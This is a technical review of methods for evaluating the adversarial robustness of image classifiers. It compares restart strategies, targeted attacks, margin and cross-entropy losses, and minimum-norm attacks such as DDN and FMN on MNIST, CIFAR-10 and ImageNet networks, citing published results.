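Mądry and colleagues varied steps and restarts separately on their adversarially trained MNIST network, using PGD with cross-entropy at radius 0.3. Restart counts include the first run, and brackets give gradients per image.

| | 1 restart | 20 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% (40) | 90.4% (800) |
| 100 steps | 91.8% (100) | 89.3% (2,000) |

Going from 40 to 100 steps lowered robust accuracy by 1.4 points for 60 extra gradients. Going from 1 to 20 restarts lowered it by 2.8 points for 760 extra gradients, about a sixth as much per gradient. Putting all 800 gradients into a single run is not necessarily better, since Chiang and colleagues gained only 0.6 points by going from 100 to 500 steps on an MNIST network from the same group.

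More restarts kept finding new errors on this network, but each new error took more computation. Gowal and colleagues ran a tuned PGD attack for 1,000 steps, which lowered accuracy to 88.49% with 180 restarts and 88.21% with 1,800. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that searches at random without gradients, used only 5,000 forward passes to lower accuracy to 88.56% on what appears to be the same network, so gradients evidently give poor guidance there.

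On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, adding restarts and adding steps worked about equally well. Chiang and colleagues measured 45.21% accuracy under attack with 10 restarts of 20 steps and 45.29% with one run of 100 steps, which takes half as many steps in total.

An attack can appear to have converged when more steps barely change robust accuracy, even though restarts would lower it further. This happened with another CIFAR-10 network, which Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained on a shrunken version of ImageNet and then briefly on CIFAR-10 in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. Its robust accuracy was 57.4% under 20 steps of PGD and 57.2% under 100 steps. Marius Mosbach, an outside researcher, then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts on 1,000 test images and brought it down to 52.9%.

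Some of that 4.3-point drop may come from the choice of images. A sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about ±3 points, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not give the accuracy under a single run on the same subset. AutoAttack later reduced the network's accuracy on the full test set to 54.92%, so the first estimate was too high by at least 2.3 points. The attack with 100,000 gradients per image may have found more errors than AutoAttack did.

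Restarts helped the attack very little on other networks. Doldo and colleagues let PGD jump to a new random point whenever it looped, within a total of 500 steps. This lowered robust accuracy by between 0.1 and 0.35 points on five of seven CIFAR networks and changed nothing on the other two, where PGD rarely looped. On one of the five, PGD typically looped after about 35 steps, which allows about 14 runs, and robust accuracy fell by 0.27 points.

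Restarts affect a network's measured robustness more than its rank among other networks. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranked 20 networks with 10 steps of PGD under an L2 limit, and the rankings with one and five restarts were nearly identical (a rank correlation above 0.97). *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared networks with two types of attention layer. Three random starts raised the attack's success rate on every network, but the same type remained more vulnerable. However, both checks compare an attack with a slightly stronger version of itself. If random starts have a tiny chance $p$ of success on one network for a reason that does not apply to another, a few more starts will not reveal the problem.

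### One restart for each target class

The margin loss targets whichever wrong class currently has the highest score, so whether a run succeeds can depend on where it starts. In the one-variable example from Gowal and colleagues, half of the starting points fail, so the chance $p$ that a single random start succeeds is 0.5, and two random starts succeed 75% of the time. In a harder version of the example, two random starts succeed only 25% of the time, so $p$ is about 0.13. In both versions, a pair of runs with one aimed at each of the two wrong classes always succeeds.

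The MultiTargeted attack targets a different wrong class on each restart. Each run starts from a random point and maximises $Z_t - Z_y$ for its target class $t$. The attack succeeds on an image if any run makes the network misclassify it, even as a class other than the target. On datasets with many classes, the tester can save time by targeting only the $T$ wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image.

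If the network is linear inside the allowed region, one pass over the classes is guaranteed to find an adversarial example whenever one exists. Each difference $Z_t - Z_y$ is then a linear function, so gradient ascent reaches its maximum over the region from any start. If an adversarial example exists, at least one of these maxima is positive. The margin loss is the largest of these linear functions and can have several local maxima, so the one a run reaches depends on where it starts.

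Gowal and colleagues measured the effect on a million random linear classifiers with three classes and one input variable. Ordinary PGD with two random restarts found an error in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. The rate was 100% when both wrong classes were reachable and 92.39% when only one was. Ordinary PGD did even worse when there were more classes and few were reachable. This suggests that tests of robust networks with ordinary PGD may miss errors, because a good defence leaves few wrong classes within reach.

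Gowal and colleagues found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are nearly linear around each image. On those networks, one MultiTargeted run per class beat ordinary PGD with hundreds of random restarts. The table compares the two attacks using the same amount of computation. The PGD column uses the best settings from a grid search for each network, while MultiTargeted used the same settings for all networks. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

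| Network | Gradients per image | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 180,000 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 180,000 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 180,000 | 88.49% | 88.89% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 1,800,000 | 88.21% | 88.43% |
| MNIST, Gowal and colleagues | 180,000 | 91.98% | 92.96% |
| MNIST, Gowal and colleagues, small | 180,000 | 74.13% | 73.56% |

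The differences on CIFAR-10 are only about half a point, but they remain after 180 random restarts, so $p$ is close to zero on the images that account for them. Ordinary PGD had stopped improving, and more random starts could not have closed the gap with a reasonable amount of compute.

The result reverses on the larger MNIST networks, and the restart formula shows how this can happen. With 180 runs and nine classes, MultiTargeted gives each class only 20 runs. Suppose only one class can succeed, and each run aimed at it has a 5% chance. MultiTargeted then fools the network 64% of the time. Using all 180 runs without targets fools it 84% of the time if each run has a 1% chance, but only 16% of the time if each has a 0.1% chance. Targeting helps when it makes a run at the right class more than about nine times as likely to succeed as an ordinary run. On a nearly linear network, a run at the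 right class succeeds almost 100% of the time. On a network with a rugged loss surface, such a run can still get stuck, and the other eight ninths of the runs are wasted.

Gradient measurements fit this account. Gowal and colleagues computed the gradients of the logits at 100 random points around each image. The more these gradients point in the same few directions, the closer the network is to linear. The small MNIST network was more nearly linear than the two larger ones, and it is the only MNIST network in the table on which MultiTargeted won.

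The choice of attack can also change which of two networks looks more robust. On ImageNet at radius 16/255, ordinary PGD made a network with extra denoising layers look more robust than a standard one. Under MultiTargeted, the two were about equally robust. The designers had trained both networks against attacks with random target classes, which may have left few wrong classes that an attack could reach.

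Gowal and colleagues suggest dividing a limited budget by first tuning the optimiser, loss and step size with one run, then using whatever is left for restarts. With 100 steps and 50 restarts, tuning alone lowered the figure for the MNIST network from the published 89.62% to 89.03%.

### Targeted and untargeted APGD

Croce and Hein made the same comparison for APGD with the DLR loss, using 100 steps per run. The untargeted version used five random restarts, and the targeted version ran once towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. Outside MNIST, the targeted version gave lower robust accuracy than the untargeted version on 35 of 36 networks. The exception was a network whose output is discontinuous, which makes its gradients of little use to either version.

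| Network | Untargeted, 5 restarts | Targeted, 9 classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| CIFAR-10, sensible adversarial learning | 48.41% | 35.93% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial interpolation training | 49.40% | 37.54% |
| ImageNet, radius 4/255 | 32.0% | 27.7% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 89.75% | 90.57% |

The budgets were unequal, at 500 gradients against 900, which may account for part of the smaller gaps, but four more random restarts are unlikely to explain gaps of 12 points. The second and third networks in the table look more robust than Mądry and colleagues' network under the untargeted attack but are far less robust under the targeted one. A researcher who used only the untargeted attack would have wrongly reported both networks as improvements.

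The targeted runs also needed far fewer gradients. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, they reduced robust accuracy to 44.28% with 900 gradients per image, slightly below the 44.51% that Gowal and colleagues' tuned PGD had reached with 180,000.

On MNIST the targeted version was weaker on six of nine networks, stronger on two and equal on one, even though it used 80% more gradients. AutoAttack still uses the targeted version everywhere because Square Attack, another part of the ensemble, makes up for it on MNIST. Square Attack alone gave the lowest robust accuracy on eight of the nine networks and tied for the lowest on the ninth.

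## Margin loss against cross-entropy on adversarially trained networks

In the first test of the margin loss on adversarially trained networks, it gave a weaker attack than cross-entropy. Mądry and colleagues attacked their own MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with PGD, using each loss in turn. On MNIST, with 40 steps and one start for both losses, robust accuracy was 94.0% with the margin loss and 93.2% with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 it was 46.8% with the margin loss and 45.8% with cross-entropy, even though the margin loss had 30 steps and cross-entropy only 20.

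Croce and Hein made the same comparison with far more computation in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. They tested APGD against six versions of PGD on cross-entropy, the DLR loss and the margin loss, with the same budget for each. Unless stated otherwise, their figures for single networks below come from PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4, the fixed-step version that most often gave the lowest robust accuracy.

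On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network the two losses now nearly tied, leaving accuracy at 90.29% with cross-entropy and 90.30% with the margin loss. On their CIFAR-10 network the margin loss was still about a point weaker, leaving accuracy at 45.77% against 44.81% with cross-entropy. Too few steps therefore probably explain the margin loss's early deficit on MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10.

### The average over 43 defences

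Croce and Hein ran these attacks on 43 published defences against L∞ perturbations. The table gives the average robust accuracy.

| | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed-step PGD | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

The margin loss beats cross-entropy by about 4.5 points on average here, but the results for individual networks look quite different.

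| Network | No attack | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training, MNIST | 98.53% | 90.29% | 90.30% | 90.51% |
| Plain adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.81% | 45.77% | 46.30% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 84.92% | 55.21% | 54.03% | 54.16% |
| Pang and colleagues, with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 80.89% | 56.01% | 44.36% | 44.87% |
| Pang and colleagues, without it, CIFAR-10 | 93.52% | 85.72% | 0.53% | 0.58% |
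| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 81.30% | 78.94% | 40.21% | 50.03% |
| Taghanaki and colleagues, MNIST | 98.86% | 20.27% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Across all 43 networks, the margin loss has an average advantage of 4.4 points over cross-entropy, but three networks account for about three quarters of the 190-point total. They are the version of Pang and colleagues' defence without adversarial training (85 points), Atzmon and colleagues' network (39) and Taghanaki and colleagues' network (20). Without these three, the average advantage falls to 1.15 points. Excluding two more networks with gaps above 11 points reduces it to 0.6.

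The margin loss gave the lower robust accuracy on 26 of the 43 networks, and cross-entropy did on the other 17. The median difference over the 43 networks is only 0.36 points.

The gap between cross-entropy and the margin loss has a numerical cause on at least one network, that of Atzmon and colleagues. Its logits are so large that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, and rescaling them lets cross-entropy match the margin loss. The DLR loss does not depend on the logits' scale, yet it did ten points worse than the plain margin on this network. Even the best DLR run, which used much larger steps, left robust accuracy at 44.45%.

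Cross-entropy can fail just as badly in practice. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), APGD with cross-entropy could not reduce the robust accuracy of one classifier, CaiT-C, to 0% at an L∞ radius of 255/255, even after extensive tuning. The attacker can replace the whole image at that radius, so any robust accuracy above zero is a failure of the attack. The researchers switched to a "modified DLR loss", which is the margin loss because its formula has no denominator.

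### Networks with ordinary logits

An adversarially trained network normally has small logits, so the cross-entropy gradient doesn't vanish and the margin loss has less of an advantage. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos compared the losses on 25 such networks from RobustBench, changing only the loss. Each attack was a single run of 100 PGD steps of size ε/4, starting from the unperturbed image so that a lucky random start could not favour either loss.

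The margin loss gave the lower robust accuracy on 22 of the 25 networks, cross-entropy on two, and they tied on one. The average difference was 1.7 points and the median 1.3. The margin loss led by an average of 1.5 points on CIFAR-10, 2.6 on CIFAR-100 and 0.8 on ImageNet. The table shows six of the networks. Its last column is for an attack that uses cross-entropy for 50 steps and the margin loss for the next 50.

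| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss | Cross-entropy, then margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 52.24% | 52.59% | 53.55% | 50.29% |
| Accelerated adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 46.28% | 47.44% | 47.97% | 45.33% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.47% | 54.21% | 54.39% | 53.45% |
| Addepalli and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 56.00% | 51.88% | 51.97% | 51.45% |
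| Geometry-aware training, CIFAR-10 | 66.67% | 60.40% | 60.59% | 59.78% |
| Plain adversarial training, ImageNet | 32.64% | 32.64% | 33.16% | 30.00% |

Attacks using cross-entropy matched or beat those using the margin loss only on networks with plain adversarial training or a faster version of it. The margin loss had its largest advantage on networks trained with a modified objective. Geometry-aware training, for instance, gives more weight to images near the decision boundary, and cross-entropy overstated the robustness of a network trained this way by more than six points.

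The pattern has exceptions. In Croce and Hein's tests, the margin loss was 1.6 points stronger on a CIFAR-10 network with plain adversarial training and early stopping. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also compares the two losses in the same 20-step PGD on adversarially trained networks. The margin loss was stronger by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, 1.0 on CIFAR-100, 2.4 on Tiny-ImageNet and 3.2 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. So with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, either loss can be stronger, and the gap is seldom much more than a point.

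### Why the two losses miss different images

Cross-entropy can be a poor guide for an attack even when its gradient is healthy. In *SDM* (May 2026), Liu, Hu and colleagues ran two attacks on the same image at radius 8/255. PGD with cross-entropy reached a point where the correct class had a probability of 30.3% and its nearest rival 20.2%, so the network still classified the image correctly. The attack they label "C&W" found a point where the correct class had 34.7% and a rival 57.5%. Cross-entropy was higher at the failed point (1.196) than at the successful one (1.057). Robey, Pappas and colleagues had constructed such a case on paper, and this one occurred in an actual attack.

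Rounding did not cause the failure, since no logit at the failed point was larger than about 1.4 in absolute value and the correct class's probability was far from 1. The attack failed because probability was spread across the wrong classes. The most likely wrong class held only 29% of their combined probability, so 71% of the weight in the cross-entropy gradient went to raising the logits of the other eight. At the successful point, one wrong class held 88% of the combined probability.

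Liu and colleagues counted the CIFAR-10 test images on which "C&W" succeeded and PGD with cross-entropy failed, using several networks with plain adversarial training. They found 190 on a ResNet-18, 192 on a GoogLeNet and 202 on a VGG-19, or about 2% of the test set. On these images, cross-entropy was on average about 0.1 higher at PGD's failed point than at the successful C&W point.

Attacks using the margin loss and cross-entropy each fail on some images where the other succeeds, in roughly equal numbers. On a ResNet-34 with plain adversarial training, PGD with cross-entropy and "C&W", run for 500 steps each, both fooled the network on 54.71% of the images. PGD with cross-entropy alone fooled it on another 1.84%, and "C&W" alone on a different 1.57%. Robust accuracy was 43.45% under PGD with cross-entropy and 43.72% under "C&W", but 41.88% if an image counts as safe only when it survives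 both attacks.

Liu and colleagues cite the 2016 paper for "C&W" and describe the attack as minimising the perturbation directly, but they also constrain the perturbation to the radius, as PGD does. Their attack may therefore not be the same as PGD with the margin loss. With that caveat, their results for other training methods agree with those of Antoniou and colleagues. MART, HAT and LOAT are variants of adversarial training that change the training objective. The table gives robust accuracy for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, converted from attack success rates. The last two columns show Liu and colleagues' own attack, SDM, and AutoAttack.

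| Training method | PGD, cross-entropy | "C&W" | SDM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 43.45% | 43.72% | 41.21% | 41.30% |
| MART | 51.53% | 46.30% | 45.57% | 44.90% |
| HAT | 53.09% | 49.37% | 47.08% | 46.76% |
| LOAT | 54.90% | 50.72% | 48.96% | 48.61% |

MART appears to improve on plain adversarial training by 8.1 points under cross-entropy. The improvement is 2.6 points under "C&W" and 3.6 under AutoAttack. All three attacks rank the four methods in the same order, but cross-entropy overstates MART's gain by more than a factor of two.

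One possible reason is that the changed objectives leave the network less confident, with the probability of error spread over several classes. This would dilute the cross-entropy gradient, as in the example above, while the margin loss would still target a single wrong class. These papers did not compare the spread between training methods, so the explanation is a guess.

Results on larger and newer networks mostly favour the margin loss, but the comparisons are less controlled. *MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) compared APGD using cross-entropy with ACG, a conjugate-gradient relative of APGD, using the margin loss. Both had five restarts, but APGD ran for 50 steps and ACG for 100. On 12 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, the margin loss was always ahead, by 0.9 to 3.2 points. Some of that lead surely comes from ACG being the better optimiser and running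 for twice as many steps. Despite both advantages, the margin loss was ahead on only three of five ImageNet networks, and behind by 0.2 points or less on the other two.

Liu and colleagues attacked five robust ImageNet networks, including several transformers, for 100 steps at radius 8/255. PGD with cross-entropy was stronger than "C&W" on all five, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. Antoniou and colleagues, however, found the margin loss as strong as cross-entropy or stronger on four ImageNet networks trained at 4/255. The larger radius, the newer architectures or the unclear meaning of "C&W" could each explain the disagreement, and no test separates these explanations.

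### Where the margin loss fails

In Croce and Hein's tests, the margin loss did worst on a CIFAR-10 network from Wang and Zhang's bilateral adversarial training, which classified 92.82% of unperturbed images correctly. Using the best of seven search procedures for each loss, they measured robust accuracy of 61.03% with cross-entropy, 56.71% with the margin loss and 35.15% with the DLR loss. AutoAttack reduced it to 26.93%, so testing with the margin loss alone would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by about 30 percentage points.

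All three best results came from steps of size 2ε. With steps of ε/4 and momentum, the margin loss left robust accuracy at 65.76%. So the loss is only part of the problem on this network, and ordinary small steps along its gradient are ineffective. Ma and colleagues' explanation, an imbalance between the slopes of the two logits, would fit these results, but Croce and Hein did not test it.

Croce and Hein found that the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than the DLR loss and never more than 5 points better. The margin loss beat the DLR loss on all 25 of Antoniou and colleagues' networks, which are more ordinary, by 0.4 points on average and 1.5 at most. Dividing by a logit gap, as the DLR loss does, therefore makes the attack slightly weaker on most adversarially trained networks and much stronger on a few unusual ones.

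The margin loss can also get stuck chasing a wrong class that is out of reach, as in Gowal and colleagues' example. Antoniou and colleagues show the same trap under an L2 limit, in a linear classifier with three classes, where cross-entropy reaches the other wrong class. (With the numbers as printed, the radius would have to be about 0.5 for an adversarial example to exist, and they state 0.4.)

Cross-entropy also works better against randomised defences. In all nine settings that Croce and Hein tested with APGD, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the DLR loss, by 0.6 to 5.4 points. They point out that maximising cross-entropy lowers the network's confidence in the correct class, which helps when an image has to stay misclassified under noise. They did not test the plain margin loss in these settings.

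### L2 perturbations

Under an L2 limit, the choice of loss hardly matters. Croce and Hein tested five CIFAR-10 networks at radius 0.5, and the margin loss and cross-entropy never differed by more than 0.45 percentage points. Cross-entropy was slightly stronger on four of the five. On an ImageNet network at radius 3, the margin loss was stronger by 0.8 points, or eight of the 1,000 images tested.

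The gap between the two losses is smaller on the six L2 networks than on the 43 L∞ networks, probably more because the six include no masked defences than because of the norm. None of the six has the inflated logits that produced the large differences in L∞. The norm may still narrow the gap somewhat. For the three training methods that appear in both sets, the losses differed by 0.3, 0.9 and 1.6 points in L∞ and by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 points in L2.

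Liu and colleagues report much larger differences in L2, in favour of cross-entropy. On the ResNet-34 trained with MART, at radius 1.0, robust accuracy was 39.58% under PGD with cross-entropy and 51.40% under "C&W". However, the results at other radii suggest that the loss is not the cause. On the network with plain adversarial training, PGD fooled 98.70% of the images at radius 2.0 and 99.99% at radius 3.0. "C&W" fooled 94.27% at radius 2.0, 94.73% at 2.5 and 94.74% at 3.0. An attack that uses the whole radius should keep improving as the radius grows, but "C&W" barely improved after 2.5. It behaves more like a minimum-norm attack with a penalty that is too weak for some images, so the comparison is weak evidence about the margin loss inside PGD.

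### Attacks that combine or replace the losses

If each loss misses images that the other finds, an attack can use both in one run. Antoniou and colleagues' switching attack does this within the same 100 steps, using cross-entropy first and then the margin loss. It beat the better of the two single losses on all 25 networks, by an average of 1.05 points on CIFAR-10, 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and 2.08 on ImageNet. The gain was large on the plainly trained networks where the two losses had nearly tied. On one ImageNet network, for example, both losses reached 32.64% and the switching attack reached 30.00%.

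Switching from the margin loss to the DLR loss made almost no difference (−0.06 to +0.04 points). The two losses have the same numerator and evidently lead the search to similar regions. Cross-entropy helps because it pushes toward several classes at once, which seems to be a strength in the early steps but is a weakness when it has to finish the attack.

Two other attacks support this reading, since both start with a different loss and finish with the plain margin loss. GAMA-PGD adds to the margin loss a term based on the squared distance between the current logits and those of the original image, and decays that term's weight to zero. The MD attack, from Ma and colleagues, uses only one of the margin's two logits for the first half of a run and the full margin for the second half, then swaps to the other logit in the next restart.

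On the CIFAR-10 network with plain adversarial training, a single 100-step run left robust accuracy at 50.05% with GAMA-PGD and 50.34% with the MD attack. Antoniou and colleagues' three-stage attack, which moves from cross-entropy to the margin loss and then to the DLR loss, reached about 49.9% with the step-size schedule of either of those attacks. The plain margin loss left robust accuracy at 52.59%, but it used a fixed step size, so part of the improvement may come from the schedules. Over the 15 CIFAR-10 networks, the three-stage attack and the other two differed by less than half a percentage point, except on the geometry-aware network, where GAMA-PGD was 1.1 points weaker.

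Switching between losses seems to matter, because optimising them all at once works much less well. Guo and colleagues' attack raises several losses together by maximising a smooth version of the smallest one. With cross-entropy, the margin loss and the DLR loss, it was about 0.2 points weaker on four large networks than APGD with cross-entropy alone. A point that has to raise all three losses at once is a compromise, and the attack apparently loses the variety that makes switching useful.

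Guo and colleagues gained more from new losses than from combining the old ones. They ran APGD with four standard losses and four that earlier researchers had found by automated search. The searched losses are nested softmax expressions that a person would be unlikely to write by hand. On all 17 networks, one of the searched losses had the highest success rate, ahead of cross-entropy, the margin loss and the DLR loss. Replacing the three standard losses in the combined attack with three searched ones made it 2.0 to 2.8 points stronger.

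Even so, the eight losses agree most of the time. Of the adversarial examples the combined attack relied on, 61.3% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on ImageNet came close to the highest value found for each of the eight losses. The choice of loss affects the outcome only on the minority of images that are hard to fool, so it changes the result by only a point or two on most networks.

The minimum-margin attack of Gao and colleagues runs PGD towards each wrong class separately, as Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack does. On CIFAR-10 it lowered robust accuracy to 48.64%, compared with 50.87% for the ordinary margin loss and 51.73% for cross-entropy. Separating the targets thus lowered accuracy by a further 2.2 points, more than twice the reduction from replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss, but it took nine times as many gradients.

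Gao and colleagues target only the few wrong classes with the highest logits, one after another, and stop as soon as one run fools the network. This cut the running time by 76% on CIFAR-10 and by 98.5% on CIFAR-100, which has 99 wrong classes to try. They also compared seven ways of rescaling the logits, including the targeted DLR loss, and the unscaled logits fooled the network on the most images. However, their test network had ordinary adversarial training, so it did not have the masked gradients that rescaling can fix.

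SDM is designed for cases like the image that the network still classified correctly despite its high cross-entropy. It first lowers the probability of the correct class, then lowers the other classes one at a time, in order of probability, so that the leading wrong class gains what they lose. It repeats this cycle several times. On the ResNet-34 with plain adversarial training, SDM reached 41.21% in 500 steps, against 41.30% for AutoAttack. Across four training methods and two datasets, it was on average 0.25 points weaker than AutoAttack and used 15% to 20% of the computation.

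SDM uses probabilities, which Carlini and Wagner rejected in favour of logits after early tests on an ordinarily trained network. Probabilities are usable on adversarially trained networks because the logits stay small. On a network like Atzmon and colleagues', SDM would probably have the same vanishing gradients as cross-entropy, but Liu and colleagues did not test it on a defence of that kind.

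## The original attack compared with newer attacks at equal cost

PGD with the margin loss uses the original attack's loss but not its search method, which made the attack well known in 2016. That year, Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with the best earlier ones on ordinarily trained networks, without giving each attack equal computation. Theirs always reached the target class. To turn an MNIST digit into a random wrong class, their L0 attack changed 16 pixels on average. JSMA, an older attack that picks pixels in pairs by their effect on the network's outputs, changed 45 in the better of its two versions. On CIFAR-10, the L0 attack changed 13 pixels and JSMA changed 58.

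Carlini and Wagner report that their L0 and L2 attacks need 2 to 10 times less distortion than earlier attacks. This slightly overstates the L2 advantage on MNIST, where their attack needed a mean distance of 1.36 and DeepFool needed 2.11.

Part of the original attack's advantage in L2 seems to have come from Carlini and Wagner's weak reimplementation of DeepFool. Rony later ran both attacks on the same small architectures and the same ImageNet classifier, using Foolbox's DeepFool and giving the original attack its full budget. On CIFAR-10, the mean distances in 2016 were 0.17 for the original attack and 0.85 for DeepFool, while Rony's were 0.154 and 0.180. On ImageNet, the original attack had the smaller mean distance in 2016 (0.32 against 0.91), but DeepFool had the smaller one in Rony's tests (0.380 against 0.469), although it failed on 1.5% of the images. The original attack kept a clear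 lead only on MNIST, where DeepFool failed on a quarter of the digits.

### Adjusting a radius instead of a constant

The strongest alternatives to the original attack are newer minimum-norm attacks that have no penalty constant. One of these is Rony's DDN ("decoupled direction and norm"). At each step, it scales the cross-entropy gradient to a set length, adds it to the perturbation, and rescales the result so that its length equals the current radius. The radius shrinks by 5% if the last perturbed image fooled the network and grows by 5% if it did not.

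One increase and one decrease together multiply the radius by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the radius shrinks by 0.25% every two steps when an image alternates between the two sides of the decision boundary. The step size is 5% because 100 steps can then reduce the radius from 1 to about 0.006, roughly the smallest change that survives rounding to the 256 levels of an image file.

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to other norms. Their attack, FMN, keeps the perturbation inside the radius instead of exactly on it, and uses the margin loss instead of cross-entropy. Until it finds its first adversarial example, it sets the radius from a linear estimate of where the boundary lies:

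$$\varepsilon = \|\delta\|_p + \frac{M(x+\delta)}{\|\nabla M(x+\delta)\|_q}$$

Here $M$ is the margin, and $q$ is 2 for the L2 norm and 1 for L∞. FMN keeps the original attack's loss but replaces its search. In the earlier example of a linear network with a gap of 2 logits and a slope of 4, FMN's estimate from a single gradient is 0.5, which is exactly the distance to the boundary. The original attack, starting from $c = 0.001$, doesn't cross the boundary until its fourth round.

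### Results with the full budget

Rony gave the original attack nine values of $c$ with up to 10,000 steps each. With early stopping, it used 54,007 gradients per image on the undefended MNIST network and 36,009 on the undefended CIFAR-10 network. DDN used 1,000. The table gives the mean L2 distance for untargeted attacks, with robust accuracy in brackets at radius 1.5 for MNIST and 0.5 for CIFAR-10. The undefended CIFAR-10 network is larger than the one in the comparison with DeepFool.

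| Network | Original attack, up to 90,000 steps | DDN, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.396 (42.1%) | 1.424 (45.2%) |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 2.081 (73.0%) | 1.844 (69.9%) |
| MNIST, trained on DDN examples | 2.518 (88.0%) | 2.487 (87.6%) |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.134 (0.2%) | 0.143 (0.1%) |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 0.691 (57.1%) | 0.673 (56.9%) |
| CIFAR-10, trained on DDN examples | 0.886 (67.9%) | 0.869 (68.0%) |

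The original attack found shorter perturbations than DDN on both undefended networks, but longer ones on all four adversarially trained networks. Most gaps are small. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the original attack's perturbations were 2.7% longer on average, and robust accuracy was 0.2 points higher than under DDN. On their MNIST network, the accuracy gap was larger, at 3.1 points. Taking the best result on each image from these two attacks and DeepFool lowered accuracy there to 67.3%, so DDN also missed some images that another attack fooled the network on.

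The choice of $c$ probably explains some of the change in order. On MNIST, Rony found that the best value ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$ depending on the image, and that adversarially trained networks often needed larger values. The nine rounds therefore have to cover values of $c$ that differ by a factor of about 65,000.

On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, the original attack reached a chosen class with slightly smaller perturbations than DDN. Its mean distance was 0.280 over all nine wrong classes, compared with 0.287 for DDN, and 0.391 on the hardest class for each image, compared with 0.405. On MNIST the two attacks performed equally well.

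On ImageNet, the original attack did worse than DDN even with its full number of iterations. For untargeted attacks, its mean distance was 0.469, compared with 0.362 for DDN with 1,000 steps. The original attack took more than 35 hours on 1,000 images. DDN with 100 steps took about ten minutes and reached a mean distance of 0.383, but failed on 0.4% of the images.

The original attack performs much worse in very short runs. After Rony tuned the attack's step size and starting constant for a budget of 100 steps, it reached the hardest target class on only 31.7% of MNIST digits with a fixed $c$, or 69.9% with 25 steps for each of four values of $c$. DDN reached that class on every digit in 100 steps.

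### The same networks under a limit

Pintor and colleagues compared the attacks at 1,000 forward passes, or about 2,000 queries counting backward passes. They set the original attack to try nine values of $c$ with 250 steps each, so the comparison covered only about the first four values. They ran every attack with several settings. The table gives the median L2 distance over 1,000 images using the best setting for each image, followed in brackets by the median using one setting for all images.

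| Network | Original attack | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 4.22 (5.15) | 1.71 (2.01) | 1.23 (1.42) |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 0.67 (0.86) | 0.64 (0.66) | 0.61 (0.67) |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues | 0.74 (1.00) | 0.73 (0.77) | 0.69 (0.74) |

On the CIFAR-10 networks, the original attack is 7% to 10% behind FMN when each image gets its best setting and 28% to 35% behind when all images share one setting, so it depends much more on tuning than the other two attacks do. A tester who runs a library's defaults uses one setting for all images.

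On MNIST, the original attack came within 10% of its final distance only after 799 of its 1,000 forward passes, so it was probably still improving when it reached the limit. With the full budget, Rony measured a median of 2.11 on the same network, half the figure under the limit. That is still well above FMN's 1.23, so a longer run makes up only part of the difference.

On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the original attack reached a median perturbation of 0.605 in a full run of up to 90,000 steps, while FMN reached 0.61 in 1,000. The two figures come from different implementations and possibly different images, but they suggest that the original attack can match FMN on this network if it takes many more steps.

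Carmon and colleagues claimed 62.5% robust accuracy for their network at an L∞ radius of 8/255, and by 2021 other attacks had lowered the figure to 59.5%. The median L2 distances in the table cannot show whether a fixed-radius attack with the margin loss would have lowered it by the same three points.

### A benchmark with a fixed number of queries

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared far more attacks under one limit. It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and the original researchers' code, with up to 2,000 queries per image. A counter wrapped around the network cuts off the gradients when the queries run out and keeps the best adversarial example the attack reached, so an implementation isn't penalized for returning its last image instead of its best one.

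The score measures how close an attack comes to the best result from the whole collection. For each image, Cinà and colleagues took the smallest perturbation that any attack found, and drew the curve of robust accuracy against radius that these perturbations imply. They then compared the areas under the curves:

$$\text{score} = \frac{A_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{A_0 - A_{\text{best}}}$$

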